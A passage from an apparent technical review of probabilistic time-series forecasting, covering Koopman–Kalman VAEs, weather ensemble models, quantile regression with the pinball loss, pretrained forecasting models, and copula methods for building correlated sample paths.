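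The KL term at each step penalizes only the information in $z_h$ that the transition from $z_{h-1}$ did not already predict. The encoder can leave out the values before step $h$, because given $z_{h-1}$ they add no information about $z_h$. It needs $y_h$ and all later values, because they do add information about $z_h$.

The design goes back to two lines of work. Variational recurrent networks, from 2015, add a latent variable to each step of a recurrent network. The network's hidden state sets the prior for the next $z_h$ and also feeds the decoder. Deep state-space models keep the latent chain closer to the classical form. In DeepState, from 2018, a recurrent network sets the parameters of a linear state-space model with normal noise, whose likelihood has an exact formula.

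### K²VAE: a linear system in a learned space

K²VAE, whose encoder uses only the history, builds its latent dynamics from two classical tools. The first, Koopman theory, represents a nonlinear system as a linear one by tracking suitable functions of the state. Suppose $a$ becomes $0.9a$ at each step and $b$ becomes $0.5b + a^2$. The rule for $b$ is nonlinear in $(a, b)$, but if we also track $a^2$, which becomes $0.81a^2$, a fixed $3 \times 3$ matrix gives the next values of all three. In general the list of functions has to be infinite, so K²VAE learns a finite list as an approximation.

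The model first cuts the history into patches. Each patch contains the values of all channels over the same stretch of time, which lets the model mix information across channels. A linear layer turns each patch into a vector, and a small feed-forward network $\psi$, the learned measurement function, maps that vector to $v_i$ in the space where the dynamics should be linear. With 24-step patches, a 96-step history gives four of these $v_i$ vectors, and a 720-step horizon requires thirty more.

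Next, the model fits a matrix that takes each vector to its successor. The local part comes from least squares on the current history alone:

$$K_{\mathrm{loc}} = [v_2, \dots, v_n]\,[v_1, \dots, v_{n-1}]^{\dagger},$$

where $\dagger$ denotes the pseudoinverse. Four vectors provide only three transitions, so this matrix has rank three at most, and it maps every direction outside the span of the first three vectors to zero. The model adds a global part $K_{\mathrm{glo}}$, learned from the whole training set, and uses the sum $K = K_{\mathrm{loc}} + K_{\mathrm{glo}}$.

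The model forecasts by repeatedly applying this matrix to the first history vector, which gives $K^{i-1} v_1$ for history patch $i$ and $\hat v_k = K^{n+k-1} v_1$ for future patch $k$. The thirtieth future patch needs 33 multiplications, so a component that should stay constant shrinks to 18% of its size if the matrix scales it by 0.95 each time, and grows fivefold if the factor is 1.05. The second tool, a Kalman filter, is meant to correct this drift.

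A Kalman filter estimates the hidden state of a linear system from noisy measurements by alternating between a prediction and a correction. K²VAE starts it from the last history vector, $z_0 = v_n$. A small Transformer reads the differences between the history vectors and their linear reconstruction and outputs a correction signal $u_k$ for each future patch. The prediction step is

$$\hat z_k = A z_{k-1} + B u_k, \qquad \hat P_k = A P_{k-1} A^\top + Q,$$

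where $P_k$ is the covariance of the state. The update step then treats the linear forecast $\hat v_k$ as if it were a measurement:

$$G_k = \hat P_k H^\top (H \hat P_k H^\top + R)^{-1}, \qquad z_k = \hat z_k + G_k(\hat v_k - H \hat z_k), \qquad P_k = (I - G_k H)\hat P_k.$$

Here $H$ is a matrix, not the horizon. The gain $G_k$ sets how far the state moves towards $\hat v_k$. The model learns $A$, $B$, $H$, $Q$ and $R$ during training. Rounding errors can make $P_k$ an invalid covariance matrix, so the model computes $P_k$ with an algebraically equivalent formula that adds two positive terms.

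Finally, K²VAE adds $u_k$ to $z_k$ once more and draws the latent vector from a normal distribution with the sum as its mean and $P_k$ as its covariance. The decoder has two networks with the same structure as $\psi$, one for the mean of the future patch and one for its standard deviation. Besides the ELBO, the loss includes the squared error between the history and its decoded linear reconstruction, which encourages $\psi$ to learn a space where the linear model works.

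The filter's "measurements" are the model's own forecasts, so they bring no new information about the future, but each update still shrinks the covariance. In one dimension with $A = 0.8$, $Q = R = H = 1$ and no initial uncertainty, prediction alone gives variances of 1, 1.64 and 2.05 over the first three steps, as in the true series, while the filter gives 0.50, 0.57 and 0.58. Training can restore the growth by making $R$ large, which turns off the correction. Wu and colleagues show that the filter can reproduce the Koopman forecast as $R$ goes to zero, but in that limit the covariance of $z$ also goes to zero.

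The equations for $P_k$ also do not depend on the data. If the starting covariance is fixed, the spread of $z$ is therefore the same for a calm history and a volatile one, and only the decoder can adapt the width of the forecast intervals to the history.

### What removing parts of K²VAE does

Wu and colleagues removed or changed one component at a time and trained each variant five times. The table gives the average CRPS. ETTm1 contains readings from electricity transformers taken every 15 minutes, so 720 steps cover 7.5 days.

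| Variant | Electricity, 720 steps | ETTm1, 720 steps | Exchange rates, 30 steps | Solar power, 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.057 | 0.294 | 0.009 | 0.367 |
| No Koopman part | 0.074 | 0.443 | 0.014 | 0.385 |
| No Kalman part | 0.089 | 0.398 | 0.011 | 0.375 |
| No Transformer on the residuals | 0.082 | 0.359 | 0.015 | 0.398 |
| Correction signal only added at the end | 0.069 | 0.322 | 0.013 | 0.423 |
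| Correction signal only inside the filter | 0.063 | 0.315 | 0.011 | 0.388 |
| Global matrix only | 0.065 | 0.311 | 0.011 | 0.374 |
| Local matrix only | failed | failed | 0.012 | 0.450 |

Both main parts, Koopman and Kalman, help on every dataset. Wu and colleagues conclude that the Koopman part matters more. This holds on ETTm1, but on Electricity, removing the Kalman part hurt results more. The local matrix alone was numerically unstable at long horizons, as its low rank would suggest. Adding it to the global matrix improved the ETTm1 result by 0.017, less than the standard deviation between training runs (about 0.025).

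On ETTm1, removing the Koopman part raised the CRPS by 14% at 96 steps, 11% at 192, 11% at 336 and 51% at 720. If the linear system mainly prevented errors from accumulating, its benefit should grow steadily with the horizon, but it grew only at 720 steps, where the reduced model may have trained badly. The electricity scores also look odd, because the full model's CRPS falls from 0.080 at 192 steps to 0.054 at 336 while its normalised absolute error rises from 0.102 to 0.107.

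With latent dynamics, a long forecast takes little computation. On ETTm1, K²VAE took 0.26 seconds per sample for 96 steps and 1.00 seconds for 720.

### VAIKAE: a random start and a deterministic path

VAIKAE, the September 2026 model by Frion and colleagues, also advances a latent state with a learned matrix $K$, but its only randomness is in the starting point $z_0$. Later steps have no KL term because the transitions add no noise. The first step has none either, because the likelihood of each future state can be computed exactly, so training doesn't need a bound on it.

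The invertible network $\phi$ produces part of the latent vector. This part has as many components as the state and lets the model recover the state exactly. An ordinary network $\chi$ produces extra components, because the dynamics may need more dimensions to become linear and an invertible map cannot add them. This network also outputs the variances of all the components. In the forecasting benchmark, the state is the last 96 values of a single series and the extra part has 32 components. The model forecasts each channel separately.

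The loss for this benchmark combines the squared error of sampled paths with the exact negative log-likelihood, computed separately for each future state:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat y - y\|^2 - \gamma \sum_h \log p(y_h \mid x), \qquad \gamma = 0.01.$$

Frion and colleagues note that the first term alone would shrink the variances to zero, as it would for any encoder that uses only the past. They found that raising $\gamma$ improved calibration but made the point forecasts worse. A small $\gamma$ can make forecasts much too narrow. In a one-step calculation, a normal forecast minimises this loss with a standard deviation of 0.26 when the true standard deviation is 1.

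Their trained model was indeed highly overconfident, so they rescaled its spread afterwards. For each channel and lead time, they measured the spread–skill ratio on validation data and divided the forecast's standard deviation by it. This ratio is the standard deviation of the sampled forecasts divided by the root mean squared error (RMSE) of their mean, and it is close to 1 for a calibrated forecast. The good intervals on the benchmark therefore come partly from this correction and not entirely from the latent distribution the model learned.

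VAIKAE was compared with five diffusion models on six datasets, forecasting 192 steps from 96 steps of history. It had the best CRPS on weather and electricity (0.199 on both) and the second best, behind D³U, on the other four. The gap was largest on solar power, where VAIKAE scored 0.235 and D³U scored 0.186. VAIKAE had the lowest squared error on four datasets, including solar power, which suggests that its weakness there is in the spread of its forecasts rather than their mean. The comparison did not include K²VAE.

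A second experiment used satellite images of two French forests, with usable images on only about one in five dates. The model forecast the ten colour bands of each pixel from a single observation. It was trained on part of the Fontainebleau forest and tested on a later period there and on the forest of Orléans, which was not in the training data.

| Model | CRPS, Fontainebleau | CRPS, Orléans |
|---|---|---|
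| VAIKAE | 0.0241 | 0.0473 |
| Without the extra components | 0.0304 | 0.0567 |
| With an ordinary autoencoder in place of $\phi$ | 0.0276 | 0.0540 |
| Ensemble of 16 deterministic models | 0.0258 | 0.0530 |

Since the whole path follows from $z_0$, a forecaster can also improve the distribution of $z_0$ after training. Frion and colleagues adjusted its mean and variance by gradient descent to minimize the CRPS of the resulting paths on all the past observations of a pixel. This lowered the CRPS of the later forecasts to 0.0140 at Fontainebleau and 0.0244 at Orléans. The spread–skill ratios were 1.04 and 0.83, this time without rescaling.

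A noise-free linear transition limits how uncertainty can grow. The satellite experiment adds a loss term that keeps $K$ close to orthogonal so that forecasts stay stable. An orthogonal matrix only rotates the latent distribution and leaves its total variance unchanged. The forecast can still widen if variance rotates from the extra components into the part that $\phi$ decodes. For example, if a two-dimensional latent vector rotates by 5° per step and all its variance starts in the extra component, the decoded component has 25% of the variance after 6 steps and all of it after 18, then narrows again. A model that adds fresh noise at each step does not have this limit.

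### Weather ensembles with a new draw at each step

Weather forecasting uses the recursive design at a large scale. Forecasting centres run a physics-based simulation many times from slightly different starting points to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble. Each run takes a lot of computation, so several machine learning models replace the simulation with a VAE that draws a new latent variable at every six-hour step.

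Graph-EFM, the model in *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Hierarchical Graph Neural Networks*, forecasts ten days of weather in forty steps. Each step has 83 variables at 29,040 grid points, or about 2.4 million numbers. A one-shot decoder would have to output all forty states together. Graph-EFM instead generates one state at a time, assuming that each depends only on the previous two and on known inputs such as the time of day. A graph neural network, which passes information along the edges of a mesh, predicts the mean of the prior over $z_h$ from those two states, and the prior's variance is fixed at 1. The decoder turns $z_h$ and the previous states into the next state. It adds no noise, because noise drawn independently at each grid point made the forecasts worse.

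The location of the latent variable affects the spatial pattern of the forecast. The global model's mesh has four levels, from 2,562 nodes down to 42, and $z_h$ is on the coarsest. Randomness passes through the finer levels before reaching the grid, so it spreads over large regions. In a variant with latent variables at every mesh node, regional forecasts looked patchy. *Njord* (2026) uses the same scheme for ocean forecasts and notes that, with so few coarse nodes, nearly all the computation for each additional ensemble member is in the decoder.

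Training starts with the one-step ELBO. The second stage rolls the model out over several steps, with $z_h$ from the encoder, and sums the ELBO terms. Rollouts of up to 12 steps removed small patches of unphysical values that had appeared in ten-day forecasts. The last stage adds the CRPS term that corrects the ELBO's tendency towards too little spread. As in the plasma model, the term needs two paths with $z_h$ from the prior. For these two ensemble members, $\hat y$ and $\check y$, it equals, at every variable and grid point,

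$$\tfrac12\big(|\hat y - y| + |\check y - y| - |\hat y - \check y|\big).$$

This is the distance from the outcome to the interval between the two members, so the loss is zero when the outcome lies between them. But it is computed separately at each grid point, and giving it a large weight produced noise-like local patterns. The ELBO, which scores a whole state for each $z_h$, is needed to maintain the large-scale structure.

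The table gives scores for ten-day-ahead forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa pressure level (as geopotential) and the temperature two metres above the ground. GraphCast is a deterministic model that was retrained on the same data for the Graph-EFM paper.

| Model | Height: RMSE | Height: CRPS | Height: spread–skill | Temperature: RMSE | Temperature: CRPS | Temperature: spread–skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
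| GraphCast, retrained | 808 | 498 | – | 2.82 | 1.69 | – |
| GraphCast with varied weights | 960 | 590 | 0.12 | 3.58 | 2.04 | 0.13 |
| Graph-EFM, latent variables at all nodes | 756 | 333 | 0.83 | 2.55 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| Graph-EFM | 695 | 299 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Adding calibrated normal spread to a deterministic forecast would lower its CRPS by 29%. Graph-EFM's CRPS for height is 40% lower than GraphCast's, a larger reduction than spread alone would give, because its ensemble mean is also more accurate. An ensemble made from several saved versions of GraphCast's weights had almost no spread. In a regional version for the Nordic countries, Graph-EFM's spread was too small, with spread-to-error ratios of 0.75 for height and 0.53 for water vapour after 57 hours. Its developers suggest that the known weather at the region's boundary restricts the possible forecasts. The global version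 generates 80 ensemble members in 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

In *FuXi-ENS*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared a latent-variable model with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). FuXi-ENS uses a much finer quarter-degree grid and forecasts 15 days in 60 steps. Its latent variable $z$ is as large as its input, about 162 million numbers. The model adds $z$ to the last two weather states, and a deterministic network then produces the next state. The prior over $z$ depends on those two states, so the perturbations vary with the current weather. *Revealing the Potential of Learnable Perturbation Ensemble Forecast Model* (2025) describes this as the model's most significant innovation.

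FuXi-ENS replaces the reconstruction likelihood with the CRPS of eight members and adds 0.0001 times the KL divergence between encoder and prior. The members come from an encoder that receives the true next state, so the objection to VAEneu's loss applies here too, and only the KL term keeps the members from becoming identical. The spread did not vanish, and at longer lead times it was similar to that of the ECMWF ensemble. The same model trained with absolute error instead of the CRPS scored worse.

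On forecasts for 2018, a 48-member FuXi-ENS ensemble had a better CRPS than the 51-member ECMWF ensemble in 98.1% of 360 combinations of variable and lead time. Zhong and colleagues describe the scores as close, so the advantage was consistent but not necessarily large. For extreme values, such as temperatures in the top or bottom 2% for the place and season, FuXi-ENS gave better probabilities in 96.3% of 1,440 cases. FuXi-ENS takes about 10 seconds to produce one member's 15-day forecast.

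Results for tropical cyclone tracks were more mixed. Three days ahead, FuXi-ENS had smaller average position errors than the ECMWF ensemble, but in 118 of 167 forecasts the accumulated spread of its tracks was smaller than the accumulated error. The ECMWF ensemble had too much spread in 109 of 165 forecasts. A track depends on pressure and wind at many grid points over many steps, while the CRPS, which was both the training loss and the main score, evaluates each variable separately at each grid point and step.

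## Forecasting quantiles directly

A forecaster who needs only a bound or an interval for each step can skip the latent variable and sampling and train a network to output quantiles directly. The training loss must then have a quantile as its minimiser, just as squared error has the mean.

### The pinball loss

For a level $q$ between 0 and 1, a forecast $v$ and an outcome $y$, the pinball loss is

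$$L_q(y, v) = q\,\max(y - v, 0) + (1 - q)\,\max(v - y, 0).$$

At $q = 0.95$, the loss is 0.95 when the outcome is one unit above the forecast and 0.05 when it is one unit below, so minimizing the expected loss favors a high forecast. At $q = 0.5$, the loss is half the absolute error.

To find the best forecast, let $F$ be the cumulative distribution function of the outcome and raise $v$ by a tiny amount $\delta$. With probability $F(v)$ the outcome lies below $v$, and the loss grows by $(1-q)\delta$. Otherwise the loss shrinks by $q\delta$. The expected change is

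$$\big[(1-q)F(v) - q(1 - F(v))\big]\,\delta = \big(F(v) - q\big)\,\delta.$$

The expected loss therefore falls while $F(v) < q$ and rises once $F(v) > q$. Its minimum is at the $q$-quantile, defined by $F(v) = q$.

The same loss applies to the newsvendor problem, a common business decision. If a shop loses $c_u$ on each unit it is short and $c_o$ on each unit left over, its total loss is $(c_u + c_o)\,L_q$, with $q = c_u/(c_u + c_o)$. When a shortage costs 19 times as much as a surplus, the order with the lowest expected cost is the 95% quantile of demand, so the shop needs to forecast only that quantile.

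### Adding up the levels gives the CRPS

The pinball loss is the distance between $y$ and $v$, weighted by $1-q$ if the forecast is too high and by $q$ if it is too low. So we can write it as an integral over the thresholds $u$ that lie between the two. Now let $Q(q)$ be the forecast's quantile at level $q$, and integrate the loss over all levels, one threshold at a time. A threshold above the outcome counts only for levels with $Q(q) > u$, which are the levels above $F(u)$, where $F$ is now the forecast's distribution function. It contributes $\int_{F(u)}^1 (1-q)\,dq = \tfrac12(1 - F(u))^2$. A threshold below the outcome contributes $\int_0^{F(u)} q\,dq = \tfrac12 F(u)^2$. Together these give

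$$\int_0^1 L_q\big(y, Q(q)\big)\,dq = \frac12 \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(u) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le u\}\big)^2\,du = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y).$$

A network that minimises the pinball loss at many evenly spaced levels is therefore approximately minimising the CRPS at each step. The approximation is rough with few levels. For a calibrated standard normal forecast, twice the average loss over the levels 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 is 0.617, whereas the CRPS is 0.564. With these nine levels, the shape of the forecast distribution below its 0.1 quantile and above its 0.9 quantile also has no effect on the loss.

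### One output for each step and level

Wen, Torkkola and colleagues (2017) introduced MQ-RNN in *A Multi-Horizon Quantile Recurrent Forecaster* to forecast demand for products on Amazon. A recurrent network summarises the history. A second network turns this summary, plus any known future information such as planned promotions, into one context vector for each future step and one for the horizon as a whole. A small network with the same weights at every step maps that step's vector and the shared one to the step's quantiles. The output is a table with $H$ rows and one column per quantile level, or 72 numbers for 24 hours and three levels. The loss is the sum of the pinball losses over the table.

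MQ-RNN does not assume a family of distributions, draw samples, or feed its forecasts back in as inputs. Wen and colleagues advise against feeding quantiles back in because quantiles are not additive and the network would have to learn complicated functions to combine them.

Wen and colleagues use a training scheme called forking sequences, which attaches a copy of the decoder to every time point of the encoder. One pass over a series then trains the forecasts the model would have made at each point. Near the end of the series, where the horizon extends past the data, the loss leaves out the missing steps. They report that this made training much faster and more stable than cutting the series into separate windows.

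The Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), from 2021, also outputs a table of quantiles but uses a different network to produce it. The review *Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* describes its gating and variable-selection components, which give some insight into how the model uses its inputs. Both models fix their quantile levels before training, so adding a level requires retraining.

### The pretrained models

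Chronos-2 and TimesFM use the same output layer to forecast series they were not trained on. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) predicts quantiles at 21 levels: 0.01, then 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, then 0.99. It uses linear interpolation for levels in between. The model has 120 million parameters and forecasts up to 1,024 steps in one pass.

Its training loss is the pinball loss summed over the 21 levels and averaged over steps and series. Ansari and colleagues first standardise each series with the mean and standard deviation of its history, then apply the inverse hyperbolic sine, a logarithm-like function that dampens outliers. Because this transformation is increasing, undoing it on forecast quantiles gives the matching quantiles on the original scale, but undoing it on a forecast mean would give the wrong mean. Training ran for 2 million updates with histories of up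 to 2,048 values and horizons of up to 192 steps, then for another 100,000 updates at the full lengths. The data combined real series with synthetic ones, including groups of series that influence one another.

The extreme levels seem to have been worth adding. Ansari and colleagues compared the 90%, 95% and 98% intervals of models that predict quantiles that extreme, and Chronos-2 had the best calibration in 23 of 24 comparisons.

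TimesFM-2.5, from September 2025, also outputs quantiles, but it generates a long forecast one patch at a time. Its successor, described in *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026), forecasts the whole horizon in a single pass, which avoids the delay and accumulated errors of generating patch by patch. It gives nine quantiles per step, from 10% to 90%. Toto changed more between versions. Toto-1.0 predicted a mixture of Student's t distributions and sampled one patch after another, while Toto-2.0 outputs quantiles.

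| Model | Released | Parameters | Skill at single steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | September 2025 | 200 million | 0.422 |
| Chronos-2 | October 2025 | 120 million | 0.473 |
| Toto-2.0 | May 2026 | 2.5 billion | 0.444 |
| TiRex-2 | July 2026 | 83 million | 0.455 |
| TimesFM-3 | August 2026 | 330 million | 0.490 |

Yao and colleagues computed the skill scores from the pinball loss on the 100 tasks of the fev-bench benchmark. A score of zero means a model does no better than repeating the last season's values, and higher is better. The larger version of their own model, PathFM, which samples whole paths, scored 0.474.

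Most models in this group now output quantiles. At least eight of the twelve pretrained models in the benchmark paper *It's TIME* (2026) do, as do three models from September 2026 that Yao and colleagues list as concurrent work.

### Crossing quantiles

The pinball loss does not force the outputs for different levels into the right order. If a network gives 9.3 as the 90% quantile and 9.1 as the 95% quantile, the forecast assigns a probability of −5% to the range between them. Quantiles are most likely to cross where levels are close together or training data are scarce.

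Sorting the outputs at each step removes the problem, and it can only help the loss. Suppose the levels $q_1 < q_2$ have outputs $v_1 > v_2$. The pinball loss equals $\max(v - y, 0) - q(v - y)$, and swapping the two outputs leaves the sum of the first terms unchanged. The total loss falls by

$$(q_2 - q_1)(v_1 - v_2),$$

whatever the outcome. In the example this is $0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.01$. Sorting still leaves open what happens between the levels and beyond the outermost ones.

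Other remedies prevent crossing by construction. An incremental quantile function starts from one quantile and adds a non-negative step to reach the next. A spline quantile function is a rising piecewise-linear curve over all levels from 0 to 1, whose parameters the network outputs. *Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* notes that the spline version is inflexible in the tails, a problem the incremental version addresses with an extrapolation formula. Without such a formula, quantiles at levels outside the trained range are guesses. Perez-Diaz and colleagues call it unreliable to read a 0.01 or 0.99 quantile off a model trained on levels 0.1 to 0.9.

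Another design, the implicit quantile network, takes a history and a level $q$ as inputs and returns the $q$-quantile, so one network covers every level. Quantiles can still cross unless the network is built so that its output increases with $q$. If $q$ is drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$, the output is a sample from the forecast distribution, and the network resembles a VAE with $q$ as a one-dimensional latent variable. A recursive model can generate paths by feeding each sample back in as input.

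Interpolating between a few quantile levels also blurs distributions with separate peaks. In the factory example, where demand is near $+1$ or near $-1$, the 40% quantile is −0.92 and the 60% quantile is 0.92. If the network puts the median at 0, linear interpolation between these points assigns an 11% probability to demand between −0.5 and 0.5, although demand almost never falls in that range. With the levels of Chronos-2, the probability is still 6%.

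### Why quantiles do not add up

In the fuel example, the three daily 95% quantiles of the autoregressive series add up to 25.6, but the 95% quantile of the three-day total is 24.8. The daily quantiles are already exact, so more accurate forecasts would not close this gap.

Predicting more quantile levels would not determine the 95% quantile of the total either. Even if a network output every quantile of every day without error and the joint distribution were normal, the standard deviation of the total could still be anything from 0 to 3.71. At 0, the three days' deviations cancel on every path, which is possible because the largest daily standard deviation, 1.43, is smaller than the sum of the other two. The total is then always 19.5, and so is its 95% quantile. At 3.71, the days are perfectly correlated and the 95% quantile is 25.6. The daily quantiles are as consistent with 24.8 as with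 any other value in this range.

A forecaster who knows before training that the total matters can simply add it as another target with its own pinball loss. This works for a handful of quantities fixed in advance, but not when someone will choose the range of days after training.

### Building paths from quantiles

The more general repair adds a model of the dependence after the fact. Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*, use a Gaussian copula:

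1. Compute the correlation $\rho$ between neighbouring values in the history.
2. Draw $H$ normal numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, in which the numbers for steps $i$ and $j$ have correlation $\rho^{|i-j|}$.
3. Convert each number to a level with the standard normal distribution function.
4. Read off the forecast's quantile at that level, step by step.

For the autoregressive series, draws of 1.0, 0.6 and 1.2 become the quantile levels 0.84, 0.73 and 0.88, which give the path 9.0, 7.2 and 6.8. Baron and colleagues interpolate linearly between the model's quantiles and let the tails decay exponentially. The forecasting model runs only once, regardless of the number of paths.

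*Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (2026) points out that the Gaussian assumption applies only to the dependence between steps, so the forecast at each step can have any shape. The dependence is much more restricted because a single $\rho$ makes it fade steadily with distance, so hours a day apart cannot be more closely linked than hours half a day apart.

The choice of $\rho$ is also slightly wrong in principle, because the history's autocorrelation includes the slow wandering of the series, whereas a forecast starts from a known value. In the autoregressive series, $\rho$ is 0.8, but the true correlation between steps 1 and 2 of the forecast is 0.62. The copula gives the total a 95% bound of 25.1, which the total exceeds 4.0% of the time. This error is small compared with the 13% that comes from assuming independence. It would be larger for a series with a coefficient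 of 0.99, where the true correlation between the first two steps is 0.70. A trend in the history also pushes $\rho$ towards 1, even if the deviations from the trend are independent.

The factory case is harder. With $\rho = 0.8$, about 20% of the paths have the factory open on one day and shut on the other, because under Gaussian dependence the two days always share a regime only when $\rho = 1$.

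Reordering takes the dependence between steps from past data instead of a formula. To build 50 paths, the forecaster draws 50 values for each step from the quantile forecast and picks 50 past stretches of the series, each $H$ steps long. She ranks the past values at each step and gives each path the ranks of a different past stretch. If that stretch had the third-highest value on day 1 and the highest on day 2, its path gets the third-highest forecast value for day 1 and the highest for day 2. This can reproduce daily cycles and irregular patterns that a single $\rho$ cannot capture. It assumes that the past dependence between days still holds, and it cannot produce an ordering that is missing from the record. It also has the autocorrelation problem unless the chosen stretches start from conditions like the present ones.

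### How well the repairs work

Baron and colleagues compared their copula with recursive sampling from the same pretrained models (TimesFM, Chronos-Bolt and TiRex). They used series from forecasting competitions and tourism statistics, and drew ten paths per forecast. The copula's paths did about as well or better on the variogram score, which compares the typical differences between pairs of steps in the sampled paths with those in the outcome. The copula often had better CRPS too, mainly at longer horizons, which Baron and colleagues attribute to errors building up in recursive sampling. On daily series, the copula was 4 times as fast as recursive sampling for Chronos-Bolt, 72 times for TiRex and 100 times for TimesFM.

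Yao and colleagues tested more repairs on 94 tasks. Their path skill combines six scores, including the energy score, the variogram score, and the CRPS of the total and of the maximum over the horizon. The table shows results for the better of two tail treatments, with 32 paths per forecast.

| Dependence between steps | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.475 | 0.492 |
| Lockstep | 0.460 | 0.474 |
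| Taken from blocks of the data | 0.507 | 0.526 |
| D-vine, a chain of two-step copulas | 0.521 | 0.536 |
| Gaussian copula with $\rho$ from the history | 0.527 | 0.545 |

The simplest copula gave the best score with both models. PathFM, which learns the dependence in training, scored 0.546, and its lead over TimesFM-3 with the Gaussian copula is well within statistical noise.

That comparison mixes the quality of the quantiles with the quality of the dependence. To separate them, Yao and colleagues kept every value that PathFM had sampled at each step and changed only how the values were joined into paths. The original paths scored 0.552, the copula's 0.532 and independent ones 0.467. The copula, which uses one number estimated from the history, therefore achieved about three quarters of the learned dependence's gain over independent paths. It does worse when there is little history to estimate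 that number from. With only 64 past values, PathFM led TimesFM-3 by 0.032, compared with 0.007 when up to 8,192 were available.

*Multivariate Quantile Function Forecaster* (Kan, Park et al., 2022) builds the dependence between time steps into the quantile function itself. An ordinary quantile function is increasing, like the derivative of a convex function. The paper replaces the single quantile level with a vector of levels, and the derivative with the gradient of a convex function of many variables, which a neural network represents. This gradient maps one random vector to one whole path, and quantiles cannot cross. Training uses the energy score or the likelihood. The resulting model generates samples like a VAE's decoder and, unlike a direct quantile forecaster, must draw samples to estimate quantiles.

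### Choosing between quantiles and a VAE

Forecasting quantiles directly is the better choice for decisions that concern one step at a time, such as the shop's order for tomorrow or a limit on the next hour's load. The loss targets the quantile level used in the decision, while a VAE models the whole path, and its decoder noise limits how accurate its quantiles can be. The direct method also trains a single network with a single loss, so there is no KL term to balance and no risk of posterior collapse.

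The forecast also has no sampling error, which can affect interval coverage. On real data, Yao and colleagues found that increasing the number of independent paths from 32 to 1,024 raised the coverage of PathFM's 80% intervals by four percentage points.

Direct comparisons between quantile networks and VAEs are scarce. In the benchmark of Koochali and colleagues, both versions of the conditional VAE had a lower CRPS than MQ-RNN and its convolutional variant on the gold price, household power and all four internet traffic series. MQ-RNN is a weak comparison because its three training runs gave identical scores on the traffic series, and those scores matched two unrelated baselines almost exactly, so it had probably not learned anything. The VAEs beat the TFT, a stronger baseline, on four of the six series, by 28% to 79%, and the TFT was level or ahead on the other two. These are small models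 trained on one series each, so we can infer little from the results about Chronos-2 or TimesFM-3.

A VAE or another path model is the better choice when the questions span several steps and aren't known in advance, or when a simulation needs complete scenarios as input. It also has the advantage when the future splits into regimes, provided that the latent variable learns to distinguish them. For an ordinary total or maximum, a strong quantile model with a copula is competitive, and a VAE whose steps are independent given the history has no advantage over it.

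Quantile models are weakest beyond the horizon they can forecast in one pass. To go further, they have to feed back a single value per step, usually the median, which loses the spread of possible futures. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned Chronos-2, a quantile model, and the original Chronos, which samples paths, on chaotic systems. Chronos-2 was more accurate at every horizon up to 512 steps. Over 4,096 steps, however, its forecasts drifted far from the range of values the systems actually take. Their distance from the systems' long-run distribution was 9.7, compared with 0.4 for the original Chronos.

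## Other models that forecast by sampling

A VAE is one of several kinds of model that turn random numbers into sample paths. These models differ in where the randomness enters, which loss they are trained with, whether a forecaster can compute the probability of a given path, and how many times the network must run to produce a path. In the table, a pass is one run of the network, $H$ is the horizon, and $K$ is the number of denoising steps in a diffusion model.

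| Model | Source of randomness | Training objective | Likelihood of a path | Passes per path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot conditional VAE | One short vector $z$ | ELBO | Lower bound or sampled estimate | 1 |
| Step-by-step sampling | One draw per step | Likelihood of the next value | Exact | $H$ |
| Normalizing flow | A vector as long as the output | Likelihood of the path | Exact | 1, or one per component |
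| Adversarial network | A noise vector | A second network's verdict | None | 1 |
| Score-trained network | A noise vector | CRPS or energy score | None | 1 |
| Diffusion, whole window | Noise the size of the output | Error in the predicted noise | Lower bound | $K$ |
| Diffusion, step by step | The same, at every step | Error in the predicted noise | Lower bound | $K \times H$ |
| Flow matching | Noise the size of the output | Error in the predicted velocity | Exact up to solver error | Tens |

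### Drawing one value at a time

DeepAR uses a recurrent network with no latent variable. The network reads the history and outputs the parameters of a distribution for the next value. The model samples a value from this distribution, feeds it back in and repeats, so a 720-step path takes 720 network updates.

The only random variables in DeepAR are the values of the series, and the training data contain all of them. Training can therefore directly maximise the probability of a path, which by the chain rule is the product of the one-step probabilities. A VAE needs an encoder and a bound on the likelihood because its latent variable $z$ is not observed. A recursive VAE whose latent variable has collapsed is the same kind of model as DeepAR.

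The designer must choose the family of distributions in advance. *Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* reports that, for product demand, DeepAR uses a negative binomial distribution, which covers the whole numbers from zero up. With a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, it gives a 25% chance of no sales. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance gives a 16% chance of negative sales. Neither family can put half its probability near $+1$ and half near $-1$, as the factory example requires.

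Discrete tokens remove this restriction. The original Chronos divides the range of values into bins, and its network outputs a probability for each bin, so the distribution can have any number of peaks. The likelihood is still exact, since the density inside a bin is its probability divided by its width. However, the training loss ignores the order of the bins, so it penalises probability in a neighbouring bin as much as probability in a distant one. Fine resolution also requires many bins. C2FAR, a model built on DeepAR, first draws a coarse interval, then a finer one inside it, and so on. With three levels of ten choices, it can distinguish 1,000 intervals, but it needs three draws for every value.

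### Invertible maps

A normalizing flow can produce forecasts on its own, whereas TARFVAE uses one only to reshape its encoder's distribution. The flow is an invertible function $f$ that turns the future $y$ into standard normal noise, $\varepsilon = f(y; x)$. Applying the inverse of $f$ to fresh noise gives a sample path, and the change-of-variables rule, which VAIKAE also uses, gives the exact likelihood.

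The autoregressive series is also a flow, with $\varepsilon_h = y_h - 0.8\,y_{h-1}$. This function shifts values without stretching them, so the determinant in the change-of-variables rule is 1. Applying the function to the sample path 8.5, 5.6, 4.78 recovers the noise draws 0.5, −1.2 and 0.3, and the path's log-likelihood is −3.65.

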